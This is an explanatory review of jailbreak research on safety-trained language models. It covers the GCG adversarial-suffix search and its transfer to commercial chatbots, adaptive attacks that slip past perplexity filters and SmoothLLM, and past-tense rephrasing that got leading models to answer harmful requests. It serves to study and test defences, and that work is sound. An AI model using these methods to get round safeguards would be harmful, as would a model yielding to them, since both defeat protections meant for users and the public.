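# Adaptive attacks on safety-trained language models: why defences fitted to known harmful prompts fail, and how to test them

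## Safety training, fixed prompt sets and attackers who adapt

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its developer first trains it on a very large body of writing to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The resulting pretrained model will continue from almost any opening, including a request for instructions on making a weapon. Companies that offer such models as assistants therefore add safety training, which uses example prompts and human or automated feedback to teach the model to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to provide help those safeguards should have blocked.

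Developers safety-train a model on a finite set of prompts and often test it on another. An attacker can study the finished model and keep searching until they find an input that works and is in neither set. Scoring well on a fixed prompt set is therefore different from withstanding such an attacker, and much of the field's vocabulary exists to distinguish the two.

### From next-token prediction to refusal

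OpenAI set the pattern with InstructGPT, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes in three steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. People then compare alternative answers to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used similar preference training for an assistant meant to be both helpful and harmless, and updated it about once a week with fresh human feedback. Such updates can expand the prompt set, but at any given time it is still a fixed list.

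OpenAI had changed the recipe a good deal by the time of GPT-5, as Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain. In the supervised stage they attach the relevant written safety policy to each prompt, record the reasoning and answer that a model produces with the policy in view, and discard the answers that a second model judges unsafe. They then train on the same prompt with the policy removed, so that the model learns to reason about the policy unprompted. In the reinforcement stage each answer gets a safety score $s$ and a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

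$$r = h \cdot s$$

An answer with $s = 0$ scores zero, however useful it is. A polite refusal that points to a safe alternative can still score above zero through $h$.

Older refusal training rewarded a model's decision to comply or decline, which depended on the prompt's apparent intent. Yuan and colleagues call the result brittle. For example, OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic material, but refused when the question was phrased more like a wish to do it, though both versions asked for the same information. The new reward targets the answer instead of the request. In a controlled comparison, this change made answers to such dual-use questions safer and left safety on openly malicious prompts about the same. The reward still only shapes answers to prompts in the training set.

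### Where the prompts come from

The post-training recipe for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the research institute Ai2, uses 866,138 supervised examples and 378,301 preference pairs, according to *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026). None of the preference sources is labelled as safety data, although some pairs reuse safety prompts from the supervised stage. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lists 2.1 million supervised examples and 150,000 preference pairs for the later Olmo 3. One safety dataset, CoCoNot, supplies 10,957 of those examples and 2,203 of the pairs.

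Other models now write many of the prompts. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) reports that GPT-4 generated 50,050 harmful requests in 13 risk categories for WildJailbreak, a synthetic safety set. The set also contains adversarial versions paired with refusals, 82,728 of them after filtering. Although the set is large, its prompts were written to fit categories chosen in advance.

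The best-documented early collection of attacks was written by people. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States for red-teaming, which means making authorised attempts to get a system to fail so that its developers can find and fix the failures. Each worker held open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and tried to make it behave badly. After every turn, the worker saw two possible responses and picked the more harmful one. The researchers trained a preference model on these choices to give lower scores to more harmful responses, then used the scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. They collected 38,961 attacks, 17,739 of them against the one model whose comparisons supplied the training data.

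Reinforcement learning helped. Models trained with it became harder to red-team as they grew from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters, while the other kinds of model in the study did not. Even so, a minority of conversations still scored as plainly harmful.

About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Piece-work pay encouraged shortcuts, and some workers reused a single template for eliciting insults with different words. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that no worker asked for malicious code, although the models had trained partly on Python code. The released dataset also contained no attacks that asked the assistant to play a malevolent character, even though their own staff had found in informal testing that it would misbehave when asked to do so. Safety training does generalise beyond its examples to some extent, but nobody can tell from the examples where the generalisation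 stops.

Another gap is conversation length. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) points out that most safety procedures optimise a model on short, single-prompt examples, and that existing multi-turn tests commonly run for three to ten turns. In much longer conversations under persistent pressure, the paper's measure of safety fell as the number of turns grew, reaching as low as 15% at the deepest point.

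### Average-case and worst-case risk

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, set out the distinction that matters here for image classifiers, and it carries over to language models with small changes. Let $D$ be a probability distribution over prompts, for instance the prompts that ordinary users send. For a prompt $x$, let $r(x)$ be the expected harm of the model's answer on a scale from 0 to 1, where the expectation covers the randomness with which the model picks its words. Average-case risk is the expected harm over prompts from $D$:

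$$R_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,r(x)\,]$$

Worst-case risk is the maximum over the set $A$ of all inputs that an attacker can reach:

$$R_{\text{worst}} = \max_{x \in A}\; r(x)$$

What belongs in $A$ depends on the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows, can access and can spend.

A low $R_{\text{avg}}$ puts no upper limit on $R_{\text{worst}}$. Suppose that $r(x) = 1$ on a set of prompts that makes up one billionth of $D$, that $r(x) = 0$ everywhere else, and that an attacker can type any prompt in the set. Then $R_{\text{avg}}$ is $10^{-9}$ and $R_{\text{worst}}$ is 1. Random testing will rarely reveal the difference. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure that occurs one time in a billion. An attacker does not sample at random,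 so the rarity of the bad prompts under $D$ gives little protection.

The problem is worse when $A$ contains inputs that $D$ leaves out. A string of odd characters that no ordinary user would type has essentially zero weight in the average, so the model's response to it has almost no effect on $R_{\text{avg}}$. A low average does show that bad prompts are uncommon. By Markov's inequality, the share of $D$ on which $r(x)$ reaches $t$ is at most $R_{\text{avg}}/t$. That guarantee is useful to a developer who worries about ordinary users stumbling into harmful answers. Yuan and colleagues ran their comparison on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, which is a good way to estimate this sort of average but not to find the maximum.

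No practical method finds the maximum for a large model, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length, so researchers run attacks instead. If the worst input that an attack finds has harm $\hat{R}$, then $\hat{R} \le R_{\text{worst}}$, and the true maximum may lie anywhere above $\hat{R}$. Uesato and colleagues define an average version of this gap and call it the model's "obscurity" to that attack. It was sometimes very large in their image experiments. One defence, a denoiser that cleans up the image before classification, had 75% accuracy under the sort of attack its designers had used but 0% under a stronger one. A low $\hat{R}$ from a weak attack therefore can't distinguish a strong defence from an ineffective one.

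A language model can also give different answers to the same prompt on different runs. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) defines the harmful reachability of a prompt, $r(x)$, as the total probability of harmful continuations up to a fixed length, and notes that two models may both refuse a prompt but have very different values of $r(x)$. A tester who samples one answer and sees a refusal has learnt only that $r(x)$ is probably not close to 1. If it is 0.01, a hundred independent samples will contain at least one harmful answer about 63% of the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) notes that attack algorithms often use a lot of compute to search for a promising prompt, then draw a single output from it. With repeated sampling, they could probably succeed after trying fewer prompts.

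### Static, transferred and adaptive attacks

A static evaluation tests a defence against attacks that were chosen before anyone examined the defence. It takes little effort and anyone can repeat it, but it can mislead. Ganguli and colleagues found an early case of this. In earlier work with fixed test prompts, putting fourteen example conversations at the start of the model's input had looked like an effective safety measure. Against people who could change their approach, the model with those examples did no better than the plain model. They suggest that the fixed prompts may have been less adversarial.

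In a transferred attack, the attacker builds an input against one model and tries it on another, which is practical for someone who cannot inspect the target. It is a weak test of robustness, because failure may mean only that the two models differ. Uesato and colleagues describe a defended classifier that lost almost no accuracy to transferred attacks, although its true accuracy under attack was 0%. Even small differences may spoil transfer between language models if the title finding of *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* holds generally, since its models share a recipe and a dataset but differ in their random seeds. The choice of test requests also matters. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports that transferred attacks had a success rate of 0.06 on the 100 harmful behaviours of the JailbreakBench benchmark, and a rate 2.5 times as high on HarmBench, another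 benchmark.

In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or tunes the attack against the particular defence under test, using feedback from it. The attacker looks at why existing attacks fail, changes them accordingly, and tries again. Running a well-known attack with its default settings is not adaptive, even if that attack was state of the art against a different target.

How much feedback an attacker gets depends on their access to the model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which re-tested twelve language-model defences, distinguishes three levels of access. With white-box access, the attacker has the weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would alter the output. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access. The other two levels are forms of black-box access, in which the attacker can't see the weights.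 At the higher of these, the attacker can send any input and see output scores, such as the probability of each possible next token, which show whether a failed attempt came close. At the lower, the attacker sees only text, like an ordinary chatbot user. An attacker with text-only access can't use methods that need gradients or scores from the target, but a patient person or another language model can still keep rewriting the prompt.

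The attacker's identity also matters. In a jailbreak, the user attacks the model, typically to get harmful information. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make it act against the user's intent, for example by sending out the user's private files. A defence can work well against one kind of attack and be irrelevant to the other.

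### What counts as a success

Results are usually summarised as an attack success rate, the share of either harmful requests or attempts on which an attack succeeds. These two denominators can give very different rates. An attack that works on 1% of attempts, independently each time, will succeed on about 40% of requests if the attacker gets 50 tries at each. Both figures are correct, but a reader who doesn't know which denominator was used can easily misread the result.

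A person or an automated judge also has to decide whether each attack succeeded. People disagree about this. When Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers re-rate 1,000 attacks on a five-point scale, agreement was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when they reduced the scale to yes or no. Automated judges can miss harmful material, as in *Risk Under Pressure*, where the judge receives only the first 1,500 characters of each response.

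A reported risk figure should also include the attacker's computing budget. For Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the same work finds that two automated attacks could still reach a risk of 0.5 after extra safety training by reinforcement learning, but needed more computation to do so. The computation rose from 37.6 to 59.1 TFLOPs (trillions of arithmetic operations) for one attack and from 24.2 to 29.4 for the other.

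A universal jailbreak is a method that works on most harmful requests in a domain, though each source sets its own threshold for "most". It is more serious than a success on one request, which may be only a minor embarrassment, because the attacker can find the method once and reuse it.

### Lessons from image classifiers

Researchers faced much of this problem before chatbots existed. In the 2010s they found that changes to a photograph too small for a person to notice could make a neural network label it as something completely different. They called such inputs adversarial examples. Researchers then proposed dozens of defences, many with good reported results.

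Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers of all nine claimed that their defences resisted an attacker with full access. The study excluded defences with mathematical proofs. Seven relied on what the researchers call obfuscated gradients. The standard attack follows the gradient step by step towards an image that the classifier gets wrong. If the defence includes an operation with no usable gradient, this attack fails and the designers record a success, even though the adversarial images still exist.

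One simple remedy is for the attacker to run the defended classifier as normal but, when computing the gradient, replace the operation that obstructs it with a smooth approximation. With this and two related techniques, Athalye and colleagues completely broke six of the seven defences that obfuscated gradients, and partly broke the seventh. The other two defences both used adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. One of these, by Madry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy under attack on a standard set of small images, and its original claims stood.

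Researchers responded to the criticism, and by 2020 nearly every new defence came with an adaptive evaluation of some kind, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, then took thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and circumvented them all. This result is arguably more worrying than the earlier one, because most of the designers had tried to evaluate their defences properly. A common mistake was to reuse an attack designed for an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and used well-known tools, though no single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues claim only that the evidence for the underlying techniques fell short, not that the techniques are worthless.

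The rule that came out of this history is Kerckhoffs' principle, from nineteenth-century cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when the adversary knows how it works. The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues applies it to machine learning by saying that evaluations should assume the attacker knows the defence completely, even under black-box threat models. A defender may keep a small secret, like an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system, but the design itself does not count as such a secret. Designs leak and people guess them, and a test that depends on attackers not knowing the design stops being valid once they learn it. Real attackers often know much less, which is a fair objection when a company is estimating next month's abuse.

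### The same question for language models

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, tested two existing text attacks, ARCA and GBDA, on language models. The attacks inserted up to 30 tokens into a user's message to try to make the model emit a toxic word. Against GPT-2, an older model with no safety training, ARCA succeeded up to 84% of the time. Against Vicuna, an open chatbot whose fine-tuning discouraged toxic output, neither attack succeeded more than 8% of the time.

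The Vicuna result does not establish that the model is safe from attack, because the attacks used failed most tests that were known to have a solution. To build these tests, the researchers used brute force to find inputs that made GPT-2 produce a particular very unlikely token. They then ran the attacks in the same search space. ARCA solved 11.1% of the tests and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they solved 30.6% and 9.5%. The tests used only GPT-2, to limit cost, and harmless target words, and they do not show that a stronger attack would break Vicuna.

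Carlini and colleagues also attacked four models that accept images. Pixel values, unlike words, can change by tiny amounts, so the standard gradient method for attacking image classifiers applies directly. It succeeded in every case on all four models. An image reaches the language model as a series of numerical vectors, in much the same form as words do, so the attacks proved that some inputs of this form defeat the training. It was not yet known whether any sequence of ordinary text tokens could do the same. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack would find one, and within months a gradient-based search for suffixes did.

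## Optimised suffixes against chat models

That search appeared in July 2023, in Zou, Wang and colleagues' *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. The attack leaves the user's harmful request unchanged and appends an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens that a program called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) selects to make refusal less likely. Carlini and Nasr, who had conjectured that a better text attack would work, were among the co-authors. The chat models in the study are long out of date, and its success rates are only of historical interest. But researchers still use the method, and *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as a representative token-level attack.

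### What the search minimises

An attacker who wants dangerous instructions can't know how the model would word them, so there is no obvious text to aim for. Zou and colleagues aim only for the start of the answer. They write a target opening $y^\star$ in which the model agrees to help and restates the request, and they leave the rest open. If $q$ is the request, $s$ the suffix and $q \oplus s$ the two joined together, the search tries to minimise

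$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log p(y^\star \mid q \oplus s) = -\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log p\left(y^\star_m \mid q \oplus s,\; y^\star_{1:m-1}\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model assigns and $M$ is the number of tokens in the opening. A loss of zero would mean that the model is certain to open with exactly those words. A large loss means that it will almost certainly write something else, usually a refusal.

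The opening matters because a model picks each token based on all the text before it, including its own output. Once it has agreed and named the task, it is usually more likely to continue than to refuse. Restating the request also matters because, if the target were a single word of agreement, the search could lower the loss by finding a suffix that tells the model to drop the request and do something harmless instead.

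Still, the objective is only a stand-in for a harmful answer. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, found that Google's Gemma-7B, when attacked, soon gave the target opening a high probability but often refused immediately after it. They saw this only when the model had a system prompt (standing instructions from the operator) that stressed safety.

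### How gradients propose swaps

Tokens can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can, but the gradient is still somewhat useful. A language model converts each token into a vector, so an attacker can calculate how the loss would change if that vector moved slightly towards another token's vector. Swapping the token is a much bigger move, so the estimate is often wrong. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist possible replacements.

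At each step, GCG uses the gradient to rank the possible replacements at every position in the suffix and keeps the 256 most promising for each. With 20 positions, that makes 5,120 possible swaps. GCG draws 512 of them at random, runs the model on each altered suffix to get its true loss, and keeps the suffix with the lowest loss for the next step. An older method, AutoPrompt, works almost the same way but chooses one position in advance and considers replacements only there. When Zou and colleagues tried to make the open chatbot Vicuna-7B output exact harmful strings, this difference raised the success rate from 25% with AutoPrompt to 88% with GCG.

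Nasr and colleagues put GCG's search at 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries for a suffix of only 20 tokens. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) estimates that GCG takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image classifiers.

### One suffix for many requests

An attacker can recover that cost by reusing the suffix. To find one that works widely, Zou and colleagues add up the losses over several requests $q_j$ and several models $i$:

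$$\min_{s}\; \sum_{i}\sum_{j} -\log p_i\left(y^\star_j \mid q_j \oplus s\right)$$

Each request has its own target opening, but all the requests share one suffix. The search starts with one request and adds another each time the suffix works on all the current ones, which gave better results than using every request from the start. Adding gradients from different models is simple if the models divide text into the same tokens. A suffix fitted to one request on one model may depend on a quirk of either. Summing the loss over several requests and models favours suffixes that exploit something they have in common.

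Some of the optimised suffixes were partly readable. One contained what looked like a clumsy instruction to begin by agreeing, although the search had started from an arbitrary string and the objective did not reward readability. Others had less apparent structure.

### Success rates in 2023

Zou and colleagues built a benchmark called AdvBench to measure success. It has 500 harmful strings for a model to reproduce exactly and 500 harmful behaviours, which are instructions on subjects such as cybercrime, threats and misinformation. For the behaviours, an attack succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to comply. They acknowledge that deciding this may take human judgement.

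The first attacks were on open models, with full access to the weights. One suffix, fitted to 25 behaviours on Vicuna-7B, worked on 98% of 100 behaviours not used in the search. A suffix built the same way for Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, which unlike Vicuna had been through preference training for safety, worked on 84%. GBDA, one of the two text attacks that had rarely succeeded against Vicuna in the earlier study by Carlini and colleagues, worked on 6% of the same behaviours for Vicuna and 0% for Llama 2. The earlier attacks had been too weak to show that Vicuna was vulnerable.

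More surprisingly, the suffixes transferred to models they were not optimised on. Zou and colleagues optimised two suffixes on the 7B and 13B versions of Vicuna, and a third on those models and two sizes of Guanaco, another open chatbot. They then tried the suffixes on commercial models whose weights they could not see, using 388 test behaviours. The table gives the percentage of behaviours on which each approach succeeded.

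| Target model | Request alone | Best of three short suffixes | At least one of four suffixes works |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 34.5 | 46.9 |
| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0 | 36.1 | 66.0 |

The fourth suffix is the other three joined end to end, so the last column gives the attacker up to four tries per behaviour. PaLM-2's figures favour the attacker even more, because the researchers drew eight answers from it for each try and counted a success if any of them complied. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for GPT-4, with 53.6% in the text and 46.9% in the table.

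Zou and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 fared much worse than Claude 2 because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations. This made Vicuna in some sense a copy of GPT-3.5, and in image classification, attacks transfer unusually well between a model and its copies. The researchers warn that the low success rates on newer models may be misleading. They also suspected that Claude's chat interface had a content filter in front of the model. In at least one case they got past Claude 2 by adding a manual conversational step before the attack. On GPT-3.5, one researcher reworded the requests that had failed with the suffixes, spending at most 30 seconds on each, and nearly all of them then worked.

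In the run on four models, the loss fell steeply and then levelled off. Transfer to other models rose for the first half of the run and then declined, probably because the search had begun to overfit to those four.

Before publishing, the researchers shared their results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, and predicted that the examples printed in their paper would soon stop working. A company can easily block a known string, but this doesn't block new strings that the search finds.

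### Two cheap defences

GCG's suffixes look so odd that a simple check can spot them. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. For a text of $n$ tokens, *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, defines it as

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid w_{<i})\right)$$

Strings of unrelated tokens have very high perplexity compared with ordinary prose. Jain and colleagues blocked every prompt with higher perplexity than the highest-scoring plain AdvBench request. On five open models, this filter stopped essentially every GCG suffix. A variant that checks the text in windows of ten tokens, which keeps a long normal passage from hiding a short strange one, did the same but also blocked about 9% of harmless instructions on average. Jain and colleagues judged that rate untenable for a filter that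 simply drops prompts, and suggest using it to decide which prompts need further checks.

Jain and colleagues also tested an attack adapted to the filters, adding a term to GCG's loss that rewards low perplexity. The two goals conflicted. With a small weight on the new term, the suffixes nearly always passed the basic filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. With a larger weight, the attack did no better than the request without a suffix. Shorter suffixes of ten tokens passed the windowed filter 32% of the time. Jain and colleagues concluded that filters might work better for text than they had for images, but limited the claim to the optimisers then available.

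*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) exploits a different weakness, which is that GCG's suffixes often stop working if a few characters change. The defence makes $N$ copies of each prompt, randomly alters a percentage of the characters in each, and gets the model's answer to every copy. A judge marks each answer as harmful or harmless, and the user receives one from the majority. With more than six copies and random character swaps, GCG's success rate fell from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1% on both.

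Robey and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that one altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. The defence then succeeds with probability

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\,\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

For ten copies and $\alpha = 0.8$, this comes to 99.4%. For $\alpha = 0.3$ it is 15%, which is worse than altering a single copy without voting, because voting amplifies whichever outcome is already more common. The proof gets its high $\alpha$ by assuming that an attack fails whenever at least $k$ characters of the suffix change. GCG's suffixes roughly fit that assumption, but an attacker can use an attack that tolerates more changes.

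The random changes also affect ordinary users. With 20 copies and 5% of characters altered, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, dropped from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues argue that the defender still has the advantage, typically needing at most 20 queries compared with about 256,000 for the attacker. That comparison is fair if a suffix works only once, but an attacker with a reusable suffix needs to run the search only once, while the defender has to run the extra queries for every prompt that anyone sends.

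Robey and colleagues did test SmoothLLM against an adaptive attack. GCG can't compute gradients through the defence's random character changes, so they built a smooth approximation of the defence, optimised suffixes against that, and tested them on SmoothLLM itself. These suffixes were no stronger than ordinary GCG suffixes. This is the right kind of test, but the defence's own designers tried only one approach, using an optimiser that has difficulty even against undefended models.

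### Fluent attacks and a fair comparison

Attackers could try to get around both defences by searching for fluent text, which has low perplexity and usually keeps its meaning when a few characters are changed. In PAIR, one language model keeps rewriting the request in ordinary prose until another complies. BEAST builds a suffix from tokens to which the target model assigns a high probability. Two separate methods are called AutoDAN. One evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm. The other, which *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) describes, combines gradients with controlled text generation.

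The defences were weaker against fluent attacks. SmoothLLM only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, though it cut the rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces the random character changes with transformations that preserve meaning, aiming to handle a wider range of attacks while degrading ordinary answers less. In Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a perplexity filter worked extremely well against a prompt injection attack that produced garbled text but poorly against one that produced readable text. The paper also warns that code, web addresses and mathematics may naturally have high perplexity and could set off false alarms.

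None of this shows that fluent attacks are stronger overall, since researchers had tested each method under different conditions. Boreiko and colleagues tested five attacks under the same perplexity limit. They counted how often each pair of adjacent tokens, or bigram, occurs in a trillion tokens of text, and computed perplexity from those counts instead of from a neural network. A prompt passes if its bigram perplexity stays under a threshold in every window of eight tokens. The threshold lets through 99.9% of normal text.

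They then adapted every attack to the filter. For GCG, the most effective change was to consider only swaps that pass the filter. They tested ten open models on 300 requests from the HarmBench benchmark, gave each model a safety-minded system prompt, and used a fine-tuned Llama 2 model as judge. The table shows the percentage of requests on which each attack succeeded, averaged over the models.

| Attack | Original attack, no filter | Adapted attack, with filter |
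|---|---|---|
| Random search with a prompt template | 89 | 82 |
| GCG | 28 | 24 |
| AutoDAN (genetic) | 22 | 19 |
| PAIR | 13 | 13 |
| BEAST | 10 | 10 |

The filter cut the success rates of GCG and random search to roughly zero when the attacks were not adapted to it, so a designer who tested only those versions would have reported a near-perfect defence. Once adapted, both attacks remained mostly effective and did better on average than the three methods that are fluent by design.

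Boreiko and colleagues also found lower success rates than earlier papers had reported. GCG, fitted to one request at a time, succeeded on 36% of requests for Llama-2-7B without a filter, compared with 56% in the 2023 study, although the two studies used different requests, judges and system prompts. On Llama-3-8B it succeeded on 9%. Random search was the exception, with success rates above 90% on eight of the ten models before filtering, so the low rates for the other attacks don't show that the models were safe.

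Early attacks on perplexity filters also failed because they were weak. Against a windowed filter of the kind Jain and colleagues had used, an adapted random search succeeded on 62% of 50 requests for Llama-2-7B. This matched its success rate against the bigram filter but took about 4.5 times as much computation. Boreiko and colleagues say that the older filter creates a false sense of security because attacks on it require too much computation for researchers to run. Nasr and colleagues similarly argue that a defence falls far short of cryptographic security if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can beat it within a day.

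A stricter filter stops more attacks. With a threshold that passes 95% of normal text instead of 99.9%, random search had difficulty exceeding a 25% success rate on Llama-2-7B. But the stricter threshold would also block about one normal text in twenty, and even the lenient one blocks far more text in some languages than in others. It blocked one of the 300 HarmBench requests in English, but 29% of them when translated into German and 69% in Finnish.

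### The dispute over transfer

Meade, Patel and Reddy challenged the belief that suffixes transfer easily in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025). They optimised suffixes on the same groups of models as Zou and colleagues, for up to 24 hours each, and tried them on 13 open models. They measured how much each suffix raised the success rate, since some models comply with harmful requests without one. Some suffixes transferred to models such as MPT-7B-Chat, but the average rise was close to zero on all six models preference-trained for safety, which came from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families. Suffixes did not transfer even between Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, in either direction.

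These findings are consistent with the 2023 figures. When Meade and colleagues repeated part of the original experiment, they got similar results for Vicuna, Guanaco and MPT, and saw no transfer to Llama-2-7B. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4, and note that OpenAI may have patched its models since the original experiment. They attribute their different conclusion to testing a wider range of models.

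Their choice of judge may have lowered the success rates somewhat. They used Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, because they considered the string matching in the 2023 study brittle. Boreiko and colleagues later checked Llama Guard against 2,000 responses they had labelled by hand, and it missed 52% of the successful jailbreaks. Missing that many could halve a measured success rate, but it can't explain the result for Llama-2-7B, where the original string matching also detected no transfer.

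Resistance to attack varied greatly with the type of safety training. Several models trained to refuse only through supervised fine-tuning looked almost as safe on plain harmful requests as preference-trained models. But 100 steps of GCG raised attack success rates on the fine-tuned models by at least 40 percentage points, and did not raise them on two preference-trained models, Llama-2-7B and one Starling model.

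It is less clear whether preference training causes the resistance. Meade and colleagues made one controlled comparison. They trained the same 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same data, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with a form of preference training, and GCG broke both versions about equally fast. They suspect that the model or dataset was too small, but accept that other factors may matter. Several of the resistant models had also been through extensive human red-teaming, which could explain some of the gap.

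Resistance to GCG also doesn't imply resistance to other attacks. Two of the three GCG suffixes that Meade and colleagues optimised directly on Llama-2-13B failed on every request they were meant for. But in tests by Boreiko and colleagues, random search succeeded on 96% of requests to the same model.

### Gradient methods since then

Later work has extended GCG to larger models but has not made it dependable. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports successful attacks on GPT-OSS-20B, a 20-billion-parameter open model from OpenAI, though they succeeded less often than on smaller models. Suffixes optimised on one model still transferred poorly to others. The study also found that success rates were consistently higher when judged by the opening words of the answer than when GPT-4o judged its meaning, which is a reason to distrust older figures based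 on string matching.

It is unclear how much the gradient contributes. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) compares ordinary GCG with a version that picks its token replacements at random. On a Qwen model, the random version did about as well and sometimes better. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026), optimised suffixes clearly beat random ones, but the random baseline draws only one suffix per prompt and does no search. Both results are consistent if most of the benefit comes from testing many candidates and keeping the best, with the gradient adding little, at least in some settings.

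Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks "still unreliable" and generally recommend methods that work on the text directly, such as reinforcement learning or search guided by a language model. But their own gradient attack reached a 96% success rate on HarmBench against RPO, a defence that adds an optimised protective prompt. A tester whose GCG attack fails has therefore learnt little about the defence and needs to try other attacks before reporting a low success rate.

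## Refusals that failed when the request was rephrased

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) rewrote harmful requests in the past tense, so that a demand for instructions became a question about how people had done the same thing before. Many leading models of the time answered the rewritten requests. This attack needs no optimiser and uses ordinary text, whereas a suffix search takes many queries and usually produces a string odd enough for a filter to catch.

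### The past-tense test

The study used the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench and had GPT-3.5 Turbo rephrase them. Both the rephrasing and the target model's answer vary between attempts, so trying again can help. The attacker got 20 attempts at each request and succeeded if at least one answer was unsafe. The table gives the percentage of requests on which the attack succeeded. GPT-4 judged whether answers were unsafe, except in the last column, where Llama-3 70B judged the past-tense attack.

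| Target model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense | Past tense, Llama-3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0 | 27 | 11 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 5 | 25 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 74 | 25 | 47 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0 | 74 | 59 | 51 |
| o1-preview | 2 | 78 | 56 | 50 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6 | 82 | 39 | 41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 83 | 42 | 66 |
| o1-mini | 3 | 84 | 45 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 61 | 65 |
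| R2D2 | 23 | 98 | 94 | 56 |

The judges gave very different success rates, partly because Llama-3 was instructed to call an answer unsafe only if it contained specific details. According to all of them, though, the past tense raised the success rate on every model. The 20 attempts don't explain the rise, since a single past-tense attempt worked on 57% of requests to GPT-4o.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tried old GCG suffixes, optimised on Vicuna, in the same setting. According to the Llama-3 judge, these worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% to GPT-4o. A tester who relied on known suffixes would have found GPT-4o almost invulnerable, although changing the tense worked on 65% of requests according to the same judge. Similarly, R2D2 was adversarially trained against GCG, but past-tense requests succeeded against it more often than against any other model tested, though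 it was also by far the weakest against direct requests.

The two o1 models reason at length before they answer, and OpenAI had trained that reasoning on its usage policies. In successful attacks, the reasoning summary often described the question as potentially harmful, but the model then treated it as historical and answered it. The answers tended to be less specific than other models', and some would not count as jailbreaks under OpenAI's definition. The input filter that OpenAI had put in front of these models had much the same gap as the models, blocking 78% of direct requests on average but only 27% of past-tense ones.

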